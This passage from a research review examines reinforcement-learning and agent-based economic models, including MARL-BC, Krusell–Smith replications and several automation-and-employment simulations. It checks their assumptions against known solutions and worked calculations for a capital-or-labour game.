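Federico Gabriele, Aldo Glielmo and Marco Taboga presented a model called MARL-BC at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, in May 2026. Their paper, *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the real business cycle model, a standard equilibrium model in which households decide how much to work and save while productivity rises and falls at random. In MARL-BC, households learn to make these decisions by trial and error.

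All households supply a single firm and can provide both labour and capital at the same time. The firm produces with a Cobb–Douglas function and a capital elasticity of 0.36. In each period, a household receives wages and interest based on marginal products, and its capital depreciates by 2.5 per cent in most experiments and 100 per cent in the simplest one. The household then chooses what fraction of its wealth to consume and how much to work in the next period. Whatever it doesn't consume becomes its new capital.

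Its reward in each period is

log(consumption) + b · log(leisure)

where leisure is the fraction of its time that it doesn't work, and b sets how much leisure matters. A household therefore gains nothing from capital that it never turns into consumption, whereas agents in the capital-or-labour game are rewarded for capital itself.

All households share one neural network, which makes each household's choices based on information such as its own capital and the total capital in the economy. Households can still behave differently because the network's inputs include their individual characteristics.

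### One household and a known solution

With a single household and full depreciation, the model has an exact solution. If β is the capital elasticity and γ the discount factor (here 0.95), the household should always consume the fraction 1−βγ of its wealth, which is 1 − 0.36 × 0.95, or about 66 per cent. It should work the fraction

(1−β) / [b(1−βγ) + 1−β]

of its time, which is about 16 per cent with b = 5. (The paper's printed formula for labour exchanges β and 1−β, which makes a small difference to the result.) After about 10,000 training steps, the learning household had settled close to the optimal values.

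With depreciation of 2.5 per cent there is no exact formula, so Gabriele and colleagues compared the household's behaviour with a numerical solution from Dynare, a program economists commonly use for such models. The two agreed after 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Consumption also responded to a sudden rise in productivity as the standard solution predicts.

In the version with full depreciation, the formula for labour doesn't contain the amount of capital, so a household with a thousand times as much capital should work exactly as much as before. Its higher wage makes work more attractive and its greater wealth makes work less necessary, and with this reward function the two effects cancel out. Raising the capital elasticity β from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the optimal amount of work only from about 17 to 12 per cent of the household's time. In the capital-or-labour game, the same change lowers the share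 of agents who work from 90 to 10 per cent, because an agent there has to stop working to invest.

### What wear and consumption would do to the small game

Depreciation also limits how much capital an economy can accumulate. In one MARL-BC experiment with 20 households, the average household ended up with about 25 units of capital, an income of 3.3 and consumption of 2.7. The remaining 0.6 was just enough to replace the 2.5 per cent of capital that wore out.

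The same limit is easy to add to the earlier calculation for the capital-or-labour game. Suppose agents save a fraction s of their rewards and all capital wears out at the rate δ per round. In a population at the indifference point of a single process, capital per head (c) stops growing when savings only replace wear. Its ratio to labour per head (τ) is then

c/τ = (s · k / δ)^(1/(1−β)), where k = β^β · (1−β)^(1−β).

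| β | Ratio of capital to labour with 2.5% wear and no consumption | The same if agents consume four fifths of their rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^7 |

Consumption reduces capital by a factor of six at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about ten million at β = 0.9. The enormous amounts of capital in high-β runs of the game therefore depend heavily on assuming that agents consume nothing.

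The drift persists in every row of the table, because capital still exceeds labour and so the most capital-intensive process gives the highest reward. It disappears if wear is fast enough relative to saving. Between two processes with β = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the capital-intensive one gives a higher reward only if c exceeds τ, and capital can stay above that level only if δ is less than about 0.72 times s. For agents who save a fifth of their rewards, that limit is about 14 per cent wear per round. With wear of 20 per cent, they would do best in the process with β = 0.1, whichever of the two they started in.

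### Twenty households and a harder comparison

The second known solution comes from a 1998 model by the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. Its households start out identical and differ later only because of luck. Each household moves in and out of work, and the economy switches between good times, with about 4 per cent unemployment, and bad times, with about 10 per cent.

Gabriele and colleagues simulated 20 of these households with fixed working hours, so each had to learn only how much to consume. As in the original model, poor households learned to consume a much larger fraction of their wealth than rich ones did.

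Total capital in one period was also almost exactly a linear function of total capital in the period before. Krusell and Smith had assumed this linear relationship and estimated its slope, whereas MARL-BC produced it without assuming it. But this is a fairly weak test, because when only a fortieth of the capital wears out each period, total capital changes slowly and many different saving rules would produce a nearly straight line.

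The wealth distribution matched less closely. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where every household owns the same amount, to 1, where one household owns everything. The coefficient was 0.18 in the run that Gabriele and colleagues use as an illustration and 0.25 in the original model. Over repeated training runs it ranged from about 0.17 to 0.4, which includes the original value but is too wide to count as a precise match.

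### Why a known solution matters

A simulation with learning agents can fail without any obvious sign. If the agents haven't trained for long enough, the learning method is unsuitable, or the code contains an error, the program will still produce smooth averages. In the Krusell–Smith experiments, two of the four learning algorithms became unstable in large populations, while the best, soft actor-critic, earned about the same reward with 10 households as with 500. A researcher who had used one of the unstable algorithms and had nothing to compare it to could have mistaken its failures for features of the economy.

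Korecki and Carissimo used one learning method and didn't check their results against a known solution, although their game has one. In a single process where everyone owns the same amount of capital, the labour ratio should be 1−β. They had already run single-process games for nine values of β, so the test would need only nine comparisons, with everyone's capital reset to 100 after each round to keep it equal. They report that the labour ratio falls as β rises, but it could do so and still be far from 1−β. The unexplained rise in the ratio with population size is a reason to expect that some populations would miss 1−β.

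MARL-BC's closest matches come from runs with a single household, where no other agents are learning at the same time. There is still no general proof that many households learning separately will reach the equilibrium.

A simulation that matches an equilibrium model can also differ greatly from a real economy. The Gini coefficient for wealth is around 0.8 in the United States, compared with 0.18 in MARL-BC and 0.25 in the model it reproduces.

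### When capital pays some households more than others

Inequality rises sharply if households earn different returns on their capital. Gabriele and colleagues divided the 20 households into three with low returns, 14 with normal returns and three with high returns. When the low group's capital was 20 per cent less productive than normal and the high group's 20 per cent more productive, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.33. When the low group's capital earned nothing, the coefficient rose to 0.61.

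In that last experiment, the low group learned to consume almost everything it had each period. Economists call this living "hand to mouth", and many equilibrium models include it as a fixed rule for some households. Here the households learned it because their savings earned no interest and lost 2.5 per cent of their value each period.

However, these three households can't account for most of the inequality. If they owned nothing and the other 17 owned equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be only 0.15. For it to reach 0.61 with equal wealth inside each group, the three households with high returns would have to own about 72 per cent of all capital.

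In the capital-or-labour game, every unit of capital in a process earns the same return, so a similar concentration would have to come from early luck or from agents settling in different processes.

Gabriele and colleagues mention AI only as a subject for future work, suggesting a study of what happens if AI tools in the workplace raise some people's productivity more than others'. MARL-BC would suit that study because each household can have its own productivity, but it would not suit a study of whether production moves towards capital. Its only firm has a fixed β of 0.36, so workers as a group always receive 64 per cent of output.

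### Firms with different technologies

An earlier model does include firms with different capital elasticities, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 people who work and consume, ten firms and a government, all of them learning. Each firm set its own price and wage, and people chose where to work, for how long, and what to buy. A firm that charged too much was left with unsold goods.

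In most runs of the closed economy, wages were very low, so people worked little, produced little and bought little. One run became much more prosperous, so a better outcome was possible. Firms had trouble learning how to reach it because a firm that charges an extremely high price sells nothing and gets no information about which lower price would work.

Curry and colleagues added an export market that buys up to a fixed quantity of each good at any price above a minimum. They also trained the agents in stages, first consumers, then firms, then the government. Without the stages, the economy collapsed much more often.

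In the open economy, the firms that relied most on capital were more profitable and invested more. The rules again explain much of this, though it looks like the drift that Korecki and Carissimo describe. Each firm starts with 5,000 or 10,000 units of free capital that never wears out. Suppose two equally efficient firms each have 10,000 units of capital and 1,000 hours of labour. The one with β = 0.8 produces about 6,300 units and the one with β = 0.2 about 1,600, for the same wage bill. A fixed rule also makes each firm spend 10 per cent of its available money on new capital, so firms with more money automatically invest more.

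Curry and colleagues had no known solution to compare their results with, so after training they held two of the three groups (consumers, firms and the government) fixed and let the third continue learning. A large improvement would have shown that the agents were not close to an equilibrium. The extra learning added at most 3 per cent to the consumers' gains from training, 10 per cent to the firms' and 1 per cent to the government's. This check would also work for versions of the capital-or-labour game with many processes, where the algebra gives many possible outcomes, but it would not detect a population stuck in a poor process.

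*ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) has learning households and firms, a central bank that sets interest rates and a government that collects taxes, but its firms produce using only labour, with no capital.

### Prices, market power and bankruptcy

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) takes an existing agent-based model of a whole economy and makes a few of its firms learn. The economy has 1,000 workers, 100 firms that sell consumer goods, 20 that make machines, and a bank that lends to firms. Most consumer-goods firms follow a rule of thumb. For example, a firm that sold out while charging less than average raises its price. Between one and 20 consumer-goods firms instead use Q-learning to set their price and output, with profit as the reward and a large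 penalty for bankruptcy.

Each consumer visits a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest first, so competition is stronger when consumers visit more firms. The learning firms discovered three strategies:

- When consumers compared only two firms, a learning firm produced very little and charged extremely high prices. Brusatin and colleagues call this "market power".
- When consumers compared more firms, it charged slightly less than its competitors and sold much more, which they call "dumping".
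- When three or more learning firms shared one policy in a fairly competitive market, they produced moderate amounts and charged about the average price. Brusatin and colleagues call this "perfect competition", while acknowledging that they are stretching the term.

Firms that shared a policy pooled their experience in one table of estimates. When each firm had its own table, the learning firms split, without communicating, into groups with different strategies and earned higher profits. With 20 learning firms, all three strategies were in use at the same time.

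Whether agents share a policy would matter even more in the capital-or-labour game. If its agents shared one table of estimates and always chose the action with the highest one, they would all commit capital or all commit labour, and produce nothing. Sharing works in MARL-BC because every household supplies both capital and labour.

Brusatin and colleagues found that total output was higher with learning firms than without them. Output became less stable when the learning firms used dumping, which drove competitors into bankruptcy, and more stable when they charged the average price. In the 2024 abstract, the researchers say that having more learning firms always improves output.

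*Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2024 study, qualifies this. It again finds three strategies, and that firms with separate policies split into groups and gain market power. But neither output nor its volatility consistently rises or falls as the proportion of learning firms increases. The two studies are compatible if having some learning firms is better than having none, but having more isn't always better. In the 2024 simulations with a shared policy, output was highest with between seven and 15 learning firms. The 2026 paper also adds a simple theory that links the best pricing strategy to the strength of competition, so the simulation results can be compared with the theory.

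Neither result is about a shift towards capital. In the 2024 model, firms need machines and workers in fixed proportions, so they can't replace one with the other. But market power can reduce workers' share of income without a change in technology. If a product sells for 100 and 60 goes to wages, labour's share is 60 per cent. If the firm raises the price to 150 and pays the same wages, labour's share falls to 40 per cent. In the capital-or-labour game, every unit sells for 1, so firms can't reduce labour's share this way.

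The risk of bankruptcy could also make firms more cautious about using a lot of capital. Suppose two firms each have costs of 100 and sales of 110. One spends 30 on machines and 70 on wages, and the other spends 70 on machines and 30 on wages. If sales halve to 55 and both firms halve their wage bill, the first loses 10 and the second loses 30, because it still has to pay 70 for its machines. An agent in the capital-or-labour game runs no such risk, because in a bad round it only misses the chance to earn more.

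### Firms that don't know their own technology

Real managers can't look up their firm's production function. Vu, Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Production Networks*, simulated a handful of industries that buy inputs from one another without knowing how those inputs turn into output. Each industry raises or lowers its price depending on whether its last change increased its profit. To choose inputs, it tests how much more it would produce with one extra unit of each and weighs that against the input's price.

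In a small example with three industries, one industry had no use for another's goods and learned not to buy them. The network of suppliers settled into a stable pattern in 1,000 repeated runs. It also settled when one industry could substitute its inputs freely, another only partly and a third hardly at all.

Vu and colleagues count learning as successful if each industry ends up at a price and quantity on its customers' demand curve. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the model assumes that each industry can find out how far it is from the curve and bases the size of its adjustments on that distance. Once an industry reaches the curve, it stops adjusting, even if another point on the curve would be more profitable. A stronger test would compare the final prices with those that would maximise profit.

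The simulated economy has no households, workers or capital, and losses never force a firm to close. But the same rule could describe a choice between workers and machines. A firm would test which adds more output for the money, so a shift towards capital would depend on what machines and workers cost. Agents in the capital-or-labour game never compare these prices, because they can only supply what they already own.

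### Do the rules of behaviour matter?

These models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference causes a result. A cleaner comparison keeps the economy the same and changes only how firms behave. Dawid, Delli Gatti and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implications of Behavioral Rules in Agent-Based Macroeconomics*. They wrote a general rule for how firms set prices and quantities, and showed that the rules in four main families of agent-based models are special cases of it. They then put each of the four versions into the same calibrated economy, and all four produced qualitatively very similar dynamics.

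This is reassuring for modellers who have to pick one of many plausible rules. It fits the earlier finding that the split between capital and labour in a single process depends little on how agents learn, as long as they respond to pay. But all four rules come from established models, whose designers had good reason to prefer rules that give sensible results. Brusatin and colleagues' dumping firms did change the economy's stability, so a rule from outside those model families can matter. Rules that give similar results in ordinary times may also give different results after a large change such as rapid automation, so a comparison meant to inform research on automation would have to include such a change.

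### Demand decides where production goes

Wear and consumption limit how much capital accumulates, and the labour ratio falls much less when people can work and invest at the same time. When capital is plentiful, what happens to production also depends on what people want to buy.

In the earlier economy with two processes, β = 0.3 and β = 0.8, labour's share fell from 45 to 25 per cent when the second process grew from half of output to nine tenths. Suppose instead that the two processes make different goods and people always spend half their income on each. Under competition, labour's share then stays at 45 per cent however much capital there is. As capital accumulates, the second good becomes cheaper and people buy more of it, but they still spend half their income on it.

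If people find it hard to replace one good with the other, they will spend a smaller share of their income on the good that has become cheaper. Cheap factory-made furniture, for example, is no substitute for childcare. If the capital-intensive good falls to 30 per cent of spending, labour's share rises to 55 per cent. Labour's share falls, as in the earlier example, only if people substitute easily and spend a larger share of their income on the capital-intensive good.

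The capital-or-labour game is the extreme version of this last case. Every process in effect makes the same product, so demand cannot slow the move towards a high β. The game's drift therefore depends on an assumption about demand as well as on capital accumulation.

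## What do agent-based models built to study automation find about jobs?

In some agent-based models of automation, unemployment rises and stays high, while in others it returns to its old level after some years. The difference depends mostly on where new work can come from in the model and who can afford to buy what the machines produce. Unlike the capital-or-labour game, most of these models include firms that replace workers with machines or software.

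### The forces that offset job loss

Suppose firms need 30 per cent less labour for each unit they sell. If they sell as much as before, they no longer need three in ten of their workers. They would have to sell 43 per cent more to keep everyone. Otherwise, the workers who leave need to find jobs elsewhere.

Economists have argued about how reliably this happens since at least 1821, when David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles*. Bertani, Raberto and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Innovation and its Potential Consequences*, list six forces that can offset the loss, following a survey by the economist Marco Vivarelli:

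- Somebody has to build the machines and write the software.
- Machines lower costs, so firms can cut prices and sell more.
- Firms invest their extra profits in expanding.
- People who have lost their jobs accept lower wages, which makes hiring them more attractive.
- Workers who share in the gains through higher pay spend more.
- Firms invent new products and need people to make them.

These forces can't all operate at full strength, because wages can't both fall to make hiring cheaper and rise to support spending. *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) also describes a force that makes job losses worse. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work.

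The result also depends on whether we count jobs in a firm or in a whole industry. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and sell 100 units. One automates, so that it needs only 0.7 workers per unit, then cuts its price and sells 150 units. It now employs 105 people. Its competitor's sales fall to 60 units and its workforce to 60. Total sales have risen from 200 to 210, but total employment has fallen from 200 to 165. Someone who studied only firms that automate would conclude that automation creates jobs. Bertani and colleagues cite research on French firms that found more jobs at the firms that automated but fewer in their industries overall. An agent-based model can include both kinds of firm, so it can capture the job losses as well as the gains.

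### What happens when new firms can enter

*Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality* (Dawid and Neugart, 2022) simulates a single industry with 300 workers. Production consists of 11 tasks, ranked by difficulty, and each firm assigns one worker or one machine to each task. A firm's output is found by multiplying its 11 task outputs together, so doing one task 2 per cent better raises the firm's output by 2 per cent.

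Dawid and Neugart give workers the advantage in the harder tasks. In their model, a worker produces 1.46 on the easiest task and a machine 1.49, while a skilled worker produces 1.70 on the hardest task and a machine 1.54.

Each quarter, every firm uses the previous quarter's prices and wages to look for the most profitable dividing line between tasks, with machines doing those below it and workers doing those above. Firms then advertise their open jobs, and each unemployed worker applies for two. Firms offer a wage halfway between the least the worker would accept and the most the firm would pay.

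With free entry, 39 firms end up in the industry. Nearly all of them use machines for the six easiest tasks and workers for the five hardest, so together they employ about 195 of the 300 workers. Workers would be more productive than machines in four of the six automated tasks, but machines are cheaper.

Dawid and Neugart then made machines 2 per cent more productive on average. When barriers to entry kept the number of firms at 25, the firms gave more tasks to machines and hired fewer people. Profits rose, labour's share of income fell, and average real wages fell slightly.

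When new firms could enter, the higher profits attracted them. The new firms increased output and pushed the price down, so average real wages rose. Money wages still fell, because the jobs in the new firms didn't fully make up for the tasks that machines had taken over.

Entry matters so much partly because of two simplifications. Customers always spend the same total amount on the industry's product, so producing more brings in no extra money, and wages, profits and machine rents must add up to that fixed amount. Each firm also has a fixed size, with one worker or machine per task, so a profitable firm can't add a second production line. If existing firms could grow, they might provide some of the extra output, and barriers to entry might matter less.

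The type of technology also changes the result. When Dawid and Neugart made workers rather than machines 2 per cent more productive, firms gave tasks back to workers. Real wages rose with or without entry, and the labour share also rose without entry. Replacing the easiest task with a new one at the top of the range, where workers do best, also raised the labour share.

In another version, 30 per cent of the workers could do every task and the rest couldn't do the two hardest. Without entry, better machines reduced employment in both groups, but more among the less skilled. With entry, employment of highly skilled workers rose slightly. In the main version, wage inequality fell when machines improved, because machines took over the lowest-paid tasks and the people who still had jobs earned more similar wages.

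### What happens when firms invent new tasks

The industry in Dawid and Neugart's model goes through one change in technology and then adjusts to it. In *Innovation and Employment* (Neves, Campos and Silva, 2019), 100 firms innovate in every period. A firm must complete ten tasks to make one unit of output. It can try to automate one of them, which economists call process innovation, or to discover a more valuable task, which Neves and colleagues call product innovation. People must do a new task at first, but firms may later learn to automate it.

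Firms choose between the two by comparing themselves with others. A firm whose output is worth less than a certain threshold looks for new tasks, and a firm above the threshold automates unless it has nothing left to automate. Neves and colleagues ran one scenario in which about a quarter of firms fell below the threshold, and another in which about three quarters did. Each figure is an average over ten runs:

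| | Mostly automation | Mostly new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | about 60% | about 75% |
| Share of output paid as wages | about 57% | about 70% |

Both rates fell at first and then stabilised. Neves and colleagues conclude that governments could protect jobs by encouraging firms to invent new products instead of automating old ones.

However, the model's rules largely determine these figures. Neves and colleagues set the number of people who want to work equal to the number of tasks in the economy, including those that robots do. Each person or robot does one task per period, so the employment rate is the fraction of tasks that people do, and each robot leaves one person unemployed. If output doubles, the number of people who want to work doubles too, so growth can never create enough jobs for everyone.

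The wage figures follow in a similar way. Suppose people do the fraction h of all tasks, and robots cost the fraction k of the value of output. Neves and colleagues define a worker's productivity as what is left after paying for the robots, divided by the number of workers. They then set pay at h times that productivity, on the grounds that workers bargain better when fewer people are unemployed. Wages as a share of output are therefore approximately

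h · (1 − k)

This is always somewhat lower than the employment rate, as in both columns of the table. The formula gives the published figures of 57 and 70 per cent when robot costs are 5 per cent of output in the first scenario and 7 per cent in the second.

The simulation is still needed to find where h settles. About 54 per cent of the tasks in the model are impossible to automate, a figure based on a McKinsey report. Employment would fall towards that level if firms only automated. New tasks keep it higher because people do them until firms learn to automate them. So the simulation shows how a steady supply of new tasks can support employment even when firms soon automate many of them. It can't show how many people would be unemployed at a given level of automation.

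### Software that gets better at replacing workers

Bertani and colleagues built automation into Eurace, a large model with households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank. Firms that make consumer goods need machines, and the machines need software. Competing software companies hire graduates to improve their products. The chance of a better version in any month is

1 − 1/(1 + ηM)

where M is the number of months of work that their researchers have put in since the last version, and η sets how productive that research is. After ten months of work by one person, or one month by ten people, the chance is 33 per cent with η = 0.05 and 75 per cent with η = 0.3.

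A better version of the software raises the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, so firms can replace one with the other more easily. In the simulations machines were always cheaper than workers, so firms bought more machines and employed fewer people. If workers had been cheaper, firms would have hired more of them instead. When choosing software, firms weighed the savings on production costs against the licence fee and the cost of training their staff.

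Bertani and colleagues simulated 20 years with four rates of progress and without any software investment. They ran each scenario 20 times. Unemployment was similar in all scenarios for the first ten years, so a ten-year simulation would have shown hardly any sign of the later rise. Unemployment then rose steeply in the scenarios with fast progress, to levels they call "mass" unemployment, but stayed roughly constant in the one with the slowest progress.

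Two of the six offsetting forces operated. Lower prices led people to buy more goods, and more people found jobs making machines and software. But when progress was fast, these forces were too weak to make up for the lost factory jobs.

Comparison with an earlier version of Eurace shows how much machine-making jobs matter for unemployment. In the earlier version, better software made workers and machines more productive by the same proportion, so firms needed fewer of both. With fast progress, unemployment was significantly higher than in the newer version, where firms bought more machines, which created jobs making them. With slow progress, the two versions gave similar results. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of machine-making jobs, because Bertani and colleagues also changed how firms combine their inputs.

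Government benefits help explain why the economy didn't collapse, because unemployed people could still afford basic consumption. Total output was higher with fast progress than without it, but in the fastest scenario, sales of consumer goods stopped growing after the fourteenth year.

Three features of the model affect how we should interpret the job losses. First, firms never invent new kinds of consumer goods, which Bertani and colleagues acknowledge may make unemployment too high. Second, graduates in the consumer-goods firms work without machines, so software can replace only people with less education. As a result, employment of the most educated workers stayed constant, and the model can't represent AI that does office work. Third, in the later years of the fast scenarios, the elasticity of substitution rises well above one, which puts it above most estimates for real economies.

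### Who buys the extra output?

Lower prices and new products create jobs only if people have the money to buy more. For example, suppose 100 workers each make one unit a day and together buy all 100. Machines then double each worker's output. If pay doubles too, the workers can buy 200 units, and all of them keep their jobs. If pay doesn't rise, they can still buy only 100 units, which 50 workers could make. The other 50 keep their jobs only if someone else, such as the owners of the machines, buys the remaining 100 units.

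Dosi and colleagues built a model in which firms that make machines occasionally discover a radically new technology. The technology makes production more efficient and can create new industries. More advanced products take more stages to make, so they need more workers. Households buy basic goods first and then save for luxuries, so new industries depend on people having income to spare.

In the 2021 version, wages follow productivity closely and firms can't easily hire and fire, as in Western economies from the Second World War to the late 1970s. Dosi and colleagues call this a "Fordist" labour market. Jobs in the new industries made up for those lost to machines, and the economy never reached full technological unemployment. Dosi and colleagues warned against applying this result to economies with different labour markets, including today's.

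Dosi, Roventini and Virgillito (2022), in the published paper of the same title, compare this labour market with a competitive one, where wages no longer kept up with productivity. Production and consumption then stopped moving together, and job losses from process innovation tended to exceed job gains from new products. New industries could emerge in both markets, so the ability to invent new products wasn't enough to protect employment.

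Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2019), in *Technological unemployment and income inequality*, modelled an economy in which demand limits production and households can go into debt. They found that unemployment caused by technology could destabilise the whole economy, and that a larger profit share worsened the effect of inequality on growth and on booms and recessions. They also tested combinations of government spending and redistribution, and found that how well these worked depended strongly on people's behaviour and on institutions.

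The effect of automation on jobs depends on what people buy as well as how much. Dawid and Neugart describe a 2022 model by Fierro and colleagues in which automation removes many middle-skilled manufacturing jobs. Highly skilled workers gain from this and spend a larger share of their income on personal services than others do, which creates jobs for people with few qualifications. As a result, the number of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grows while the number of middle-skilled jobs falls.

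### An economy that can always sell its output

Leonard Wossnig of University College London makes the opposite assumption about demand in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. In his model, robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI works alongside people in cognitive jobs. Machines start with half of the routine tasks and half of the cognitive tasks. Robots eventually do about 95 per cent of the routine tasks. AI arrives later but spreads faster, and eventually does about 99 per cent of the cognitive tasks. Wossnig sets this path in advance, so no firm in the model decides whether to automate.

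Households spend 85 per cent of their labour income but only 35 per cent of their capital income. If 100 units of income move from wages to profits, consumption falls by 50. In the models with weak demand, firms would respond by cutting production and jobs. In Wossnig's model, investment rises by 50 instead, because he assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever people don't consume. He acknowledges that the model therefore can't produce unemployment from weak demand.

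Wossnig adds unemployment separately. He takes the labour that machines have displaced, subtracts the effect of new tasks, and counts a fraction of what remains as people out of work. Unemployment settles between 10 and 20 per cent with a moderate fraction and enough new tasks to balance automation, and approaches half of the workforce with a high fraction and no new tasks. Changing the fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points, and Wossnig says the fraction has less evidence behind it than any other number in his model.

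The calculation leaves output and total wages unchanged, so the people who still have jobs share the same total. With 20 per cent out of work, the average wage of the others would be 25 per cent higher than with everyone employed. In a real labour market, high unemployment would be more likely to hold wages down.

The model is better suited to studying who owns the wealth. In a simpler version with one channel of automation, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63 without redistribution. An income tax that paid for a universal basic income reduced it only to about 0.58, while a 2 per cent annual wealth tax reduced it to about 0.15. Some of the wealth tax's effect comes from the model's rules, under which the government receives shares at book value and share prices don't react. Wossnig considers the effect an upper limit, and he presents all his results as conditional on the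 model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

### How long it takes to find another job

Even if automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, people may not be able to move into the new ones. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) studies this with the most data-driven model in this group. The model uses a network of 464 American occupations, linked by how often people moved from one to another between 2010 and 2017.

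The model has no firms that choose between workers and machines. Instead, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues took published estimates of how likely computers are to take over each occupation. They gradually reduced the number of jobs in the occupations most at risk and increased it in the others. Each unemployed person applies for one vacancy at a time. The probability that someone from occupation i applies to occupation j is

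v_j · A_ij / Σ v_l · A_il

where v_j is the number of vacancies in occupation j, A_ij measures how easily people move from i to j, and the sum covers all occupations l.

Suppose a worker's old occupation has a mobility score of 0.6 and 10 vacancies, a related one has a score of 0.3 and 40 vacancies, and a distant one has a score of 0.1 and 100 vacancies. Multiplying each score by the number of vacancies gives 6, 12 and 10, so the worker has a 21 per cent chance of applying to the old occupation, 43 per cent to the related one and 36 per cent to the distant one. Each employer then picks one applicant at random.

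People can remain unemployed in this model even when there are enough vacancies. If 100 people each apply at random to one of 100 equally attractive vacancies, about 37 vacancies receive no application, and about 37 people go without a job because someone else was hired for the vacancy they chose. The links between occupations make this worse, because many people can end up competing for a few vacancies in one part of the network while employers in another part find nobody.

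In the main scenario, unemployment was substantially higher for about a decade. It was roughly 25 per cent higher than if people could move freely between occupations. The risk of automation alone was a poor predictor of who suffered. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same estimated probability of computerisation, 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 19 per cent among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. People in safe occupations, such as childcare workers, can also lose out if people from automated occupations compete for their jobs.

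Employment eventually recovers because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues assume that everyone works shorter hours as machines take over more of the work, which keeps the total number of jobs the same. They note that hours have fallen over the long run while unemployment rates have shown no trend. They also leave out wages, so employers can't raise pay to attract staff, and they assume that people can take a job anywhere in the country. The model can therefore show how long the adjustment might take and which occupations' workers would find it hardest, but not whether there will be enough jobs at the end.

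### Which assumptions separate lasting job loss from recovery?

The table compares the main assumptions and results:

| Model | Where new work comes from | What limits sales | What happens to jobs or wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Neugart | New firms, if they can enter | Customers' fixed total spending | Better machines lower real wages without entry and raise them with it |
| Neves and colleagues | New tasks that people do first | Nothing, everything sells | Employment settles at about 60 or 75% |
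| Bertani and colleagues | Making machines and software, and higher sales | Household income, including benefits | Lasting unemployment if progress is fast |
| Dosi and colleagues | New industries and more complex products | Household income | No lasting technological unemployment if wages follow productivity |
| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | New tasks, at a rate set in advance | Nothing, investment fills any gap | 10–20% unemployment, or up to about half without new tasks |
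| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Growing occupations, with total jobs fixed | Not in the model | Higher unemployment for about a decade |

These models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes their different results. The best evidence comes from researchers who changed one assumption and kept the rest of their model the same. Wossnig varied how much new work appears for people, as did Neves and colleagues, and in both models employment was higher when more new work appeared. Dosi and colleagues changed how the labour market sets wages, and found that new industries made up for lost jobs only when pay kept up with productivity.

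The effect on jobs also depends on how long automation continues. Dawid and Neugart raise productivity once, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulate a single shift in the demand for different occupations, so the labour market then has time to adjust. In Bertani and colleagues' model, software companies keep improving their products, so firms find new ways to replace workers before those already replaced find jobs. Recovery from a single wave of automation is therefore little evidence that workers would recover if automation continued.

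Lasting job loss can occur in these models even when machines can't do everything. In Bertani and colleagues' simulations, people still do all the graduate work, and in the competitive version of Dosi and colleagues' model, new industries can still appear. In both cases, jobs disappear faster than the economy creates new ones, either because firms have no new consumer goods to make or because too few people can afford them.

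## How are the numbers chosen, and which choices decide the result?

Modellers take some numbers from data, borrow others from earlier studies and set the rest by judgement. Korecki and Carissimo set the numbers in the capital-or-labour game by judgement. Their main result holds under some changes to the assumptions, but it reverses if production uses up the capital that agents invest, and they don't specify whether it does. The calculations for the game in this section were done for this report.

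### Does production use up the capital?

Korecki and Carissimo write that a production process "takes" labour and capital and "returns" new units of capital. This could mean that agents get their investment back plus a reward, just as a farmer still has a tractor after the harvest. The earlier calculations assumed this. It could also mean that the investment is used up, like seed corn, and agents get only the reward.

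Suppose the game treats capital like seed corn. The economy stops growing when each round's output only replaces the capital that production used up, so Y = C. In a Cobb–Douglas process with the multiplier M at 1,

Y/C = (L/C)^(1−β)

which equals 1 only if C = L. Output therefore ends up equal to the amount of labour, and the process with the fewest labourers produces the least.

At the indifference point, the fraction 1−β of agents work, so output per head settles at (1−β)τ, where τ is each agent's labour per round. The other agents commit c units of capital each, so βc = (1−β)τ, and mean capital settles at c = τ(1−β)/β. With τ = 100, this takes about a hundred rounds. The last column of the table gives the earlier case, in which agents get their capital back and it never wears out:

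| β | Mean capital, if used up | Output per head, if used up | Output per head after 5,000 rounds, if returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 63,000 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 10 | 8 × 10^24 |

The calculation assumes that agents take turns investing, so they all own about the same amount. If the same agents always invested, output per head would be about 70 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.9, so the ranking would be the same.

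The published results suggest that the program returns the capital. Korecki and Carissimo found that production rises and the labour ratio falls as β rises. These can't happen together under the seed-corn rule once capital has settled, because production then depends on how many agents work. Their public code should show which rule the program uses.

In reality, production uses up some of the capital and leaves the rest. If it uses up the fraction u of the capital that agents commit, output per head settles at

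u^(−β/(1−β)) · (1−β)τ

With u = 0.5, that is about 97 for β = 0.1 and about 5,100 for β = 0.9. The two processes tie at u = 0.78, so the result reverses only if production uses up more than about 78% of the committed capital in a round. Raw materials are used up that quickly, but robots and computers aren't. So the assumption that Korecki and Carissimo probably made is better for studying automation, though they should have stated it.

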